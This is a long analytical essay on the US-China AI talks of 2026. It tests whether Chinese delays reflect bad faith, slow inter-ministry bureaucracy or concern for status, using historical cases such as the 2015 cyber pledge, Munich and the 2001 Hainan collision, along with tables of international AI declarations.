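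Then, on November 19, Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The three leaders did not agree on any measures. Someone who suspects bad faith could say that China has only talked while building up its nuclear arsenal for three years. But a government that was using its precondition only as an excuse would have had little reason to drop it.

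### Two promises from 2015

People who say China breaks its word often cite two statements Xi made beside President Barack Obama in Washington on September 25, 2015. One was about hacking and the other about the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China had been building artificial islands.

The two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover spying on each other's governments and armed forces.

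Chinese commercial hacking did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* that intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had dropped by about 90% over two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure had contributed. The US had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the summer of 2015.

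The agreement did not last, according to the US government. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. That December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking more than 45 technology companies and US agencies over many years, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the allegations.

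Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this broke the promise, because that depends on whom the thief meant to help. Stolen jet engine designs, for example, may help both an air force and a manufacturer. The timing also fits more than one account of Chinese intentions. Xi may have promised something he never meant to do. Or China may have largely complied while it feared sanctions and wanted good relations, then stopped as the trade war began. In the second case, China would still be a poor partner for an unverified agreement, but steady pressure or benefits might keep it compliant.

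Xi said China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratlys. By the end of 2016, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had identified what looked like anti-aircraft guns and other close-range defences on all seven of China's artificial islands there. In May 2018 CNBC reported, citing US intelligence, that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. In 2022 the head of US forces in the region said China had fully militarised at least three.

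The facts are hardly in doubt, but what Xi committed China to is disputed. "Does not intend" describes a present intention, and Xi did not define militarisation. China's foreign ministry had already said publicly in April 2015 that the islands would serve military defence needs, so Washington had some warning that Beijing used "militarisation" differently. China's defence ministry later compared the weapons to a slingshot that a householder keeps ready when someone is swaggering outside the door.

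Chinese officials also blame US naval patrols. An American destroyer sailed close to one of the artificial islands in October 2015, a month after Xi spoke. Stapleton Roy, a former US ambassador to Beijing, has argued that Washington missed an opportunity by increasing patrols instead of building on Xi's statement. The patrols might explain some of the guns, but they are less likely to explain the long runways and hardened shelters, which China must have planned well ahead.

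The Spratlys case is stronger evidence that a reassuring statement from Xi can mislead, but the hacking agreement is a better guide to AI because hacking, like AI development, is private activity that outsiders can barely see. China seems to have roughly kept to the hacking agreement for a while.

### How the belief can protect itself

Someone who already believes China is acting in bad faith can interpret almost any of these events to fit that belief. Ole Holsti studied this problem in John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, who deeply distrusted the Soviet Union.

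In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Holsti went through 434 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and extracted 3,584 statements in which Dulles evaluated the Soviet Union. Of these, 2,246 were about how friendly or hostile Soviet policy was, 732 about Soviet strength, 290 about Soviet success and 316 about whether the Soviet Union was good or bad in general. He scored the statements and compared how the four measures changed over time. He also drew on memoirs and on questionnaires sent to Dulles's close associates.

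When Dulles saw Soviet policy become less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful (correlations of roughly 0.7), but his general opinion of it hardly changed (a correlation close to zero). He took friendlier behaviour as a sign that the Soviets were in trouble. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, he said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. Political psychologists call this way of thinking the "inherent bad faith model".

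This study calls for caution because Dulles was speaking in public, often to persuade Congress or allies to keep up their defences, and may have been more flexible in private. He may also have been right to distrust the Soviets, whose troops crushed the Hungarian uprising a few months after the announced troop cuts. A stable opinion suggests a closed mind only if the evidence should have changed it, and content analysis can't show whether it should have.

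Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr asked whether any Cold War leader would have produced the same results. In *The "Inherent Bad Faith Model" Reconsidered* (1981), they compared Dulles with President John F. Kennedy and with Henry Kissinger, who ran foreign policy under two later presidents. Dulles fitted the model best, while Kissinger was much more willing to revise his view as Soviet behaviour changed. So a leader can face a hostile rival without explaining away every concession.

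Jonathan Mercer's more general explanation, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), is that people attribute unwelcome acts to the other side's character and welcome ones to its circumstances. They see a rival that stands firm as aggressive, but assume that one that backs down had no choice, so they don't expect it to back down next time. Mercer tested this on crises before the First World War. When Russia gave way in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, for example, German and Austrian leaders attributed this to Russia's military weakness after its defeat by Japan, not to a lack of resolve.

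Later work suggests that Mercer understated how much governments learn from each other's past behaviour. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Still, the bias Mercer describes is easy to recognise in arguments about China. People who reason this way treat China's refusal to discuss missiles in 2024 as evidence of the party's character, but attribute its agreement to an AI dialogue in September 2026 only to Xi's wish for a successful summit.

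That account of the summit may well be true, but by Bayes' rule, an analyst can't count both refusal and acceptance as evidence of bad faith. If a refusal makes bad faith more likely, an acceptance has to make it less likely, even if only slightly.

The bad-faith case on AI comes close to breaking this rule. McGuire cites China's refusal of arms control as evidence, while Dodge and Hochberg cite its "strong preference" for arms control on AI. Both can be true if Beijing likes vague frameworks but rejects verifiable limits. But then anyone making the bad-faith case has to say in advance which agreements would count against it. McGuire partly does this by predicting that China will accept and honour limits if it falls far enough behind and fears reprisal, so a breach under those conditions would prove him wrong. But if China did comply, he would have a reason to credit American pressure, much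 as Dulles credited Soviet weakness.

The belief can also help cause the behaviour it predicts. If Washington assumes talks are a trick, it has little reason to offer anything in them and good reason to tighten export controls first. Chinese officials who already think the Americans want to hold their country back then see less point in replying. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) summarises a Chinese view that the United States criticises China for avoiding dialogue but "never took Chinese concerns seriously". American officials could read that complaint as another excuse for avoiding talks.

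### The opposite mistake

A trusting observer can make the same error in reverse, by attributing hostile acts to circumstances and friendly words to character. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo finds that leaders pay particular attention to vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they meet, while intelligence services concentrate more on the other side's military capabilities.

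British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had plenty of warning about Germany. Hitler had rearmed, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, had argued for years that Germany meant to expand by force. But each step could also be explained by a limited aim, such as reversing an unfair peace treaty or bringing German speakers under one government. If those were Hitler's only aims, he would stop once he had achieved them.

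Chamberlain met Hitler on September 15, 1938, during the crisis over the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Two weeks later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the territory. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, where most of the population was not German, which disproved the theory that Hitler had only limited grievances. Chamberlain gave Poland a guarantee by the end of that month.

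Some scholars think Chamberlain was less naive than this. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders saw the German threat fairly clearly and used appeasement to gain time to rearm. This may well be right about the general policy, but it fits less easily with the letter, which Chamberlain had no diplomatic reason to write.

Carter's case is milder. For years, his National Security Adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was much more suspicious of Soviet intentions than his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said that his opinion of Soviet goals had changed more in a week than in all his earlier time in office. One event should rarely change someone's opinion that much if they have been updating it as evidence came in.

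Each innocent explanation for Chinese silence could protect a mistaken belief in the same way. Slow ministries can explain a delay of any length. Distrust can explain any refusal, because American provocations are always easy to find. Someone who relies on these explanations should name a date or an event after which they would change their mind, just as someone who believes China is acting in bad faith should.

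### What bad faith alone predicts

Silence, delay, continued building and a refusal to admit inspectors all fit several explanations. A government might refuse inspectors, for example, because it distrusts American motives and worries about spying.

Bad faith requires Beijing to profess one intention and act on another. The clearest evidence would be Chinese officials accepting a specific limit, then helping a developer to exceed it and covering it up. Bureaucratic slowness could explain a failure to enforce the limit, but it would not explain an organised cover-up. Internal instructions to prolong talks until the Americans had committed themselves would be nearly as strong evidence, though outsiders would be unlikely to see them.

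Timing could also help distinguish bad faith from sincere distrust. A government trying to exploit American restraint would sound most interested while Washington was deciding whether to limit itself, and lose interest once the limit was in force. A sincere but distrustful government should become more willing as American restraint became easier to verify. Bad faith would also produce new objections as Washington dealt with the old ones. If Beijing blamed Taiwan, then export controls, then the choice of venue, each soon after the US had given way on the one before, it would be harder to believe that a real grievance was holding it back.

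The incident channel may eventually provide such a test. Suppose US intelligence learned of several serious AI accidents in China, and Beijing had reported none of them while regularly using the channel to ask about American ones. Slow administration would explain late reports, but not why Beijing's questions still arrived on time.

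## Slow administration: how a Chinese answer is produced

A Chinese diplomat who receives an American proposal on AI usually has no authority to answer it. Several ministries have to agree on a reply, and if the reply would commit China to something new, the Communist Party leadership has to approve it. Until then, the diplomat can pass the proposal on, ask the Americans to clarify it, and repeat China's existing position.

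*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, gives the classic explanation of why this takes so long, based on decisions about oil, coal and the Three Gorges dam. Every Chinese government body has a rank, and bodies of the same rank cannot give each other orders. A ministry that wants something done therefore has to bargain with all the others that could obstruct it. If one of them holds out, only someone above both can settle the matter. Lieberthal and Oksenberg describe the process as "disjointed, protracted, and incremental", and political scientists call the system "fragmented authoritarianism".

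The same system can move quickly. Officials argued about the dam from the 1950s until the national legislature approved it in 1992, but foreign oil companies were surveying China's offshore fields within a couple of years of the leadership's decision to let them in. Top leaders wanted the oil deals and pushed them through.

Energy policy in the 1980s is an imperfect guide to AI diplomacy today. Lieberthal later cautioned that the model drawn from it fits the economic ministries better than the armed forces or the party's own departments, and an AI proposal may concern all of them. Xi has also moved many decisions into party commissions, several of which he chairs. This should help settle disputes faster once they reach him, but it also gives officials more reason to wait for him.

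### What happens to an American proposal

Suppose the US embassy in Beijing delivers a two-page paper proposing that both governments test the most capable models for hacking ability before developers release them. The foreign ministry would normally receive it. One of its departments handles relations with Washington and another handles arms control, so the ministry first has to decide which one will draft the reply.

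Neither department knows whether Chinese developers could comply. The Cyberspace Administration, which already makes developers register public generative AI services, would have a view, as would the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, and the police and state security ministries. The armed forces would want to know whether the tests covered military models. In 2012 the party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules on official documents that require the drafting body to consult every other body whose responsibilities a document touches, and to try to reach agreement.

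Clearing a reply can take a while even if no single body is especially slow. Suppose six bodies receive the draft at once and each has a 50% chance of clearing it each month. Each would take two months on average, but the reply has to wait for all six, and the chance that all six have finished is only 18% after two months and 45% after three. If one of them objects and the foreign ministry rewrites the draft, the others may have to review it again.

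The draft then goes up the hierarchy. China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law puts the party's central foreign affairs commission, which Xi chairs, in charge of foreign policy decisions. A decision to accept a new limit on AI would probably have to reach the commission, while naming a contact person would not. Outsiders see very little of this process, so they can describe the usual procedure much more confidently than they can say where a particular American proposal stalled.

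Diplomats have good reasons not to improvise in the meantime. Zhou Enlai, China's first foreign minister, taught Chinese diplomats that there are no small matters in foreign affairs and that their own authority is limited. Party rules from 2019 also require officials to seek instructions on major matters. Saying nothing follows these rules and avoids the risk of having to retract a wrong guess in public.

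### Who handles AI

Within China, the division of labour on AI is fairly clear. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes the Cyberspace Administration as the leading regulator, with other ministries, scholars and companies influencing its drafts. The agency published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and issued a much milder final version with six other agencies on July 13. Seven agencies can therefore agree on an AI text in about three months, at least when they start from their own draft and the subject is urgent. A reply to a proposal drafted by a foreign government could easily take longer.

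Foreign governments have a harder time telling whom to ask. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing universities and research institutes that mainly represents China in international discussions. It does not regulate developers. An American agency that wrote to the association might get a warm reply that committed no ministry to anything, and an unanswered letter would be equally weak evidence of Beijing's position.

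### The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023

On the morning of April 1, 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. US embassy staff spent much of the day phoning Chinese officials without reaching anyone who would discuss the collision. Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong met Ambassador Joseph Prueher about twelve hours after it happened.

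It was a Sunday, and leaders in Beijing depended on their own navy for an account of what had happened. By the time Zhou saw Prueher, the government had taken the position that the Americans were to blame. Chinese officials then negotiated with the embassy and released the crew eleven days after the collision. The calls seem to have gone unanswered mostly because officials were unable to answer, though someone may also have told them to stay off the phone while Beijing decided what to say.

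In the 2023 case, by contrast, China decided not to take an American call. On February 4 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and the Pentagon promptly asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. On February 9 the Chinese defence ministry said it had declined because the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The foreign ministry had protested within hours of the shoot-down, so Beijing clearly had a position and was able to state it.

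An analyst who can't see inside the ministries can check whether other Chinese officials are taking a definite position on the subject, and whether Beijing later defends its silence. Both happened in 2023, and neither happened in the first hours after the 2001 collision. July 2026 looks more like 2001. When Trump said the two leaders would discuss AI, the foreign ministry answered only in general terms, and no Chinese official defended the wait as deliberate.

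### May to September 2026

On May 14, with the delegations still in Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent allowed four to eight weeks for starting the talks, and that period had ended by July 10.

Eleven days later, Reuters' sources said preparations were still at an early stage. According to AsiaOne, neither government had chosen its participants, and they had not settled on an agenda or a place. One source expected Chinese authorities to take another month to decide which officials from which ministries would go. The source also said China wanted technical rather than political discussions. This may have made the choice harder, since the foreign ministry had led China's delegation in Geneva in 2024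 and a technical delegation would need people from other ministries.

Beijing was also still working out its own policy. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, reported in early July that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. A Chinese delegation would have had trouble explaining that policy to the Americans before the government had settled it. The Trump administration had a similar problem, since it was discussing voluntary release standards with US companies but had not announced any.

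The pace picked up as Xi's trip to the United States approached. By early August, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had been to Washington, according to the Institute for China-America Studies newsletter *Trade ‘n Tech Dispatch* (2026). On September 7, Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) carried a Reuters report that two people briefed on the planning expected a dialogue in the middle of the month. But a White House official told Reuters that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September".

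Thirteen days later, Bessent and He Lifeng's teams discussed AI in New York, a little over 18 weeks after the May summit and about ten weeks after the latest date Bessent had suggested. Perhaps the White House official didn't know about the plan, spoke before it was firm, or preferred not to announce it. If a Chinese spokesperson had issued the same denial, many people in Washington would probably have called it stalling.

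Nobody outside the two governments can say precisely how much of the 18 weeks was due to each. If the Chinese ministries kept to the schedule that Reuters' source gave, they had chosen a delegation by late August. The remaining month would then be due to American indecision, joint planning or a wish to meet just before the summit.

The talks also left some doubt about which ministry was in charge. On September 24, the commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, the foreign ministry offered to continue exchanges through an AI dialogue "and other channels", as Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. The two ministries may simply have been dividing the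 work, but an American official with a follow-up question that week could plausibly have sent it to either one.

### The companies that would not meet the commission

In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. It had asked to meet Chinese officials, scholars and industry leaders in fields including AI and robotics, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). It met government officials, think tanks and some Chinese businesses, but couldn't get many of the meetings it wanted, including with some of the leading technology companies. Vice Chair Mike Kuiken called this "itself a data point" in USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

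The meaning of the data point is less clear. Razdan's *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026) cites analysts who attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective AI diplomacy. The government does have ways to influence these companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that the authorities had earlier warned top AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, partly for fear they would leak technical information. Managers who knew this could have turned the commission down without being told to.

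They also had commercial reasons to refuse. The commission exists to look for security risks in trade with China, and in 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Its delegation arrived while the US was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models. A company lawyer could easily have concluded that such a meeting would not help the company and that what was said there might end up in a report to Congress.

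About a month later, Senator Steve Daines visited technology companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou, according to McCallum and Featherston's study of congressional delegations, *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels*. So the government had no blanket ban on Chinese technology companies meeting American politicians, and who was visiting probably mattered. The visit doesn't show who made the decision in July, because the companies that met Daines may not be the ones that refused the commission.

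The refusals are weak evidence about restraint, since the commission was asking for meetings and proposed no limit on AI. They are more useful as a warning to American companies that appeal directly to Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that liked a proposed safety pledge might well ask the authorities before signing it, and would then have to wait for the same ministries that a diplomat would. An American company that got no reply couldn't tell whether the developer disliked the pledge or was waiting for permission.

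### What slow administration predicts

If slow administration is the main cause of a silence, the first Chinese replies should contain many procedural questions, such as who will attend, how senior they will be and which models the proposal covers. In July, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected something similar, telling Reuters that the first meeting might aim only to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The questions should also become narrower over time, because officials who are really preparing an answer have little reason to ask about what the Americans have already explained.

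If slow administration explains the silence, China's answer should arrive late and address what Washington asked, even if it is a refusal. Until then, spokespeople will probably stick to phrases that the leaders have already approved.

If Chinese ministries are slow, they should also be slow about things that China wants, such as the trade council. China and the US agreed in May to set up the council, whose work includes reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods. It first met on November 13, by video link, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). That was 26 weeks after the summit and nearly eight weeks after the first AI discussions.

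Suppose a government that was stalling specifically on AI would start the AI talks before the trade council 30% of the time, and one that was slow about everything would do so 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, and an analyst who put the probability of stalling at 30% would lower it to about 20%. Even that reduction may be too large, because Washington shared responsibility for the trade council's late start, and the two governments were already discussing tariffs in their regular trade talks, so neither had much need to hurry the council.

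### When delay is a choice

A stalling government can imitate all of this, including the procedural questions. Critics can also point out that Beijing answers quickly when it wants to.

| Matter | Starting point | Chinese action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tariff of 34% on Chinese goods | April 2, 2025 | Announced a 34% tariff on American goods on April 4 | 2 days |
| Essay by Anthropic's chief executive | September 12, 2026 | Criticized it on September 14 | 2 days |
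| AI talks agreed at the May summit | May 15, 2026 | Confirmed the agreement on May 19 | 4 days |
| US proposal for an incident channel | September 20, 2026, when the US made it public | Announced its agreement on September 26 | 6 days |
| First AI discussions | May 15, 2026 | Took part on September 20 | 18 weeks |
| First trade council meeting | May 15, 2026 | Took part on November 13 | 26 weeks |

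The two fastest answers are poor comparisons because neither required officials to agree on a new policy or choose a delegation. Beijing had been preparing for new American tariffs since at least Trump's election, and the spokesperson who criticized the essay was applying a line the ministry had used many times. These answers show that China can respond quickly when it has already decided its position, as the slow-administration explanation also predicts.

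The incident channel is a better test because it was a new commitment that several ministries would have to help carry out. Bessent announced the proposal on a Sunday evening, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The next day, Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) noted that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By Saturday the State Council had confirmed that China accepted, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

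This seems to count against the view that China needs months to agree to anything, but six days is probably an underestimate, since American officials may have raised the idea privately beforehand. Xi was also in the United States that week, so ministries could get a decision from him unusually fast. And agreeing to a channel takes less work than running one. In November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the coming dialogue would create.

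The record is fairly consistent when similar steps are compared. China twice agreed to something in principle within a week of a proposal or summit, and twice took months to hold the first meeting. It did this on trade as well as AI, which suggests that it is generally slow rather than making a special effort to delay AI talks. But there are only two cases of each kind, and the US took part in all four.

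Slow administration is also a weaker excuse because the leadership can speed things up. Xi had agreed to AI talks in May, and could presumably have told the ministries to choose a delegation by June. He apparently didn't, which suggests that AI talks were not among his most urgent concerns that summer. The delay would then be partly a choice, but giving the talks low priority doesn't mean he was pretending to want them.

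Some of the delay may also be deliberate. The AI discussions took place four days before Trump and Xi met in September, and the trade council met six days before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. Officials everywhere finish things just before their leaders meet, but Chinese officials may also have held back concessions to make the summits look more productive or to get something in return. A request too minor to announce at a summit would help distinguish deliberate delay from slow administration. Officials who were saving up concessions would have no reason to hold back the answer, whereas overloaded ministries would probably leave it until something forced them to act.

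## Status and face: who wrote the text and who is seen to accept it

Some American proposals might fail in Beijing even without bureaucratic delay. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, China signed a call for the responsible use of military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The State Department presented its own declaration at the same conference, and China did not join it. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* noted that Washington was promoting its own framework while China recommended working through the United Nations. Perhaps Chinese leaders found the content of both texts acceptable but did not want to sign an American one in public.

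### What face is

Face is a government's public standing before particular audiences, such as its own citizens or the developing countries it hopes to lead. The idea came into English from Chinese, which has two words for it. In *The Chinese Concepts of "Face"* (1944), the anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin distinguished *mianzi*, the prestige a person wins through success and display, from *lian*, other people's confidence in the person's decency. A government that refuses to look subordinate is mostly protecting its *mianzi*. The American sociologist Erving Goffman used the concept in *On Face-Work* (1955) to describe how people in general protect themselves and each other from embarrassment, so it is not specific to China.

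Research on status, meaning a state's rank in the eyes of other states, reaches similar conclusions without relying on Chinese terms. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko argue in *Status Seekers* (2010) that a country unhappy with its rank can imitate the leading states to be accepted among them, compete with them directly, or try to excel at something else. Signing a finished American text looks like seeking acceptance. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, looks more like an attempt to lead on China's own terms.

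Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a limit on AI is worth 2 to Beijing for its content, but Beijing would lose 3 in standing by publicly accepting an American draft. It declines. If Chinese diplomats help write the same limit at the UN and the loss falls to 1, Beijing accepts. It would reject a limit whose content is worth −2 no matter who wrote it. Status therefore changes Beijing's answer only on limits it would otherwise accept. The test is whether the answer changes when the same content has a different author.

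Richard Solomon, who worked on China for Henry Kissinger in the 1970s, wrote in *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1999) that Chinese officials liked to negotiate in Beijing, get the visitor to state a position first, and settle general principles before details. These habits make the foreigner look like the one who wants something. In July 1971, Kissinger and his hosts argued over how to announce President Nixon's planned visit, because a Chinese draft suggested that Nixon had asked to come. The final version said that Premier Zhou Enlai had invited Nixon, "knowing of" his "expressed desire" to visit.

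The Americans plainly cared about face too. Solomon's evidence is also old, comes mainly from American records, and covers a period when one or two leaders could settle almost anything. Peter Hays Gries gives more weight to the public in *China's New Nationalism* (2004). He argues that popular anger at foreign slights is partly genuine, not just stirred up by the party, and that leaders who look weak to nationalists can lose support. If he is right, Chinese leaders may be reluctant to sign an American text because of how it would look to their own public.

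### Eight texts and their sponsors

If authorship matters, China should be more willing to join texts that other governments wrote.

| Text | Main sponsor | Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | Netherlands, South Korea | Military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, February 2023, revised in November | United States | Military AI | Did not endorse | Sponsored |
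| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Risks of the most advanced AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Safe AI for development | Co-sponsored | Sponsored |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Helping developing countries build AI capacity | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea, Netherlands | Military AI | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
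| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, India | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Spain, Netherlands, South Korea | Military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Later news stories can get this record wrong. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* describes both the Hague and Seoul texts as lacking China's support. But Courthouse News, reporting from The Hague in 2023, listed China among the signatories, as RSIS does. The mistake matters because China changed course, endorsing the Dutch and South Korean text in 2023 but not the one in 2024.

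A rule that China declines American texts and joins all others gets five of the eight rows right. A rule that China declines military texts and joins civilian ones gets seven right, missing only the Hague call. Eight texts are too few to settle much, especially when someone can choose the rule after seeing the results. The second rule also has a counterexample outside the table. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, and China voted for it three months after staying out of their Seoul text.

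The March 2024 UN resolution is the biggest problem for a simple status explanation. The United States wrote the first draft and took the credit, yet China co-sponsored it. The content was easy to accept, since it excluded military AI and put no binding limit on anyone. American diplomats had also spent about four months negotiating the wording with other UN members, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored the result. The State Department, by contrast, published its military declaration first and invited others to join afterwards. Perhaps Beijing cares less about who leads than about whether it had a hand in the drafting. This is plausible, but it revises the status explanation to fit evidence already seen.

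#### The two military texts of 2023

The comparison in The Hague comes closest to varying only the sponsor. Both texts appeared in the same week and neither was legally binding, but they asked for rather different things. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) said that the participants wanted to put responsible military AI "higher on the political agenda", which commits a state to very little. The American declaration listed specific practices, and its first version included human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The State Department dropped the nuclear item before formally launching the declaration that November, with ten measures instead of twelve. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined by then and that China was "notably absent". So the nuclear item cannot have been the only obstacle, although the remaining measures went further than the Hague call.

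#### Seoul and A Coruña

The Seoul text restored the nuclear item, calling for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it in September 2024, but two months later Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This looks like good evidence for the status explanation, because Xi could make the joint statement as Biden's equal instead of adding China's name to a list of 61 countries.

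But the Seoul wording also covers the systems that inform a decision, which could include early warning and intelligence analysis, while the wording Xi accepted covers only the decision. A government that wanted to use AI for early warning could have practical reasons to accept only the narrower wording. Beijing might also have been annoyed with the Dutch government, one of the hosts, which had tightened its restrictions on chipmaking equipment four days before the Seoul text came out.

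China also declined to endorse the text from the REAIM summit in A Coruña (2026), which has no nuclear item. This is further evidence against the idea that the nuclear item kept China out in Seoul. The A Coruña text is also fairly gentle. It makes recommendations on testing, training and audit trails, and suggests visits to military AI facilities only "where feasible and consistent with national security".

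Status doesn't explain this well either. The sponsors were middle powers and Washington was not signing, so Beijing would not have looked as if it were following the Americans. China could even have gained status by joining a text that the US had refused, as China had done in Paris a year earlier. A general reluctance to accept limits on military AI outside the UN fits better. The UN doesn't seem to help on nuclear questions, though, since RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

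The eight texts therefore give only modest support to the idea that China turns down texts because Washington wrote them. A cleaner comparison would need two texts with nearly the same wording but different authors.

### One agreement in two texts

The September 2026 agreement comes close to such a comparison because each government published its own version. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's English text.

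| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Line for warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
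| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Announced | Not mentioned |

The sentences are so alike that the two delegations must have worked from a common draft and each put in its own name for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, as Trump had told reporters on September 25.

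Asked about this the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus", which suggests they had not yet agreed on the term. The Chinese text of the answer calls Washington's term a *tifa*. Michael Schoenhals explains in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) that a *tifa* is a fixed official formulation, and that the party carefully controls which ones its officials use. The spokesperson was treating "super intelligence" as Washington's formulation, not China's.

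This arrangement let Trump claim success without being publicly contradicted, and Beijing carried on as before. When Xi met Trump again on November 19, Xinhua still reported that Xi warned about the risks of "artificial intelligence".

China may have had reasons other than face for keeping the old term. Chinese laws and ministries all use *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence. The literal Chinese for "super intelligence" usually means a future system far more capable than people, so a dialogue by that name might seem to exclude the models that companies sell today. Governments also routinely publish separate accounts of summits. The two names are therefore weak evidence of concern for status, but they do show that different wording need not be an obstacle when the governments agree on the substance.

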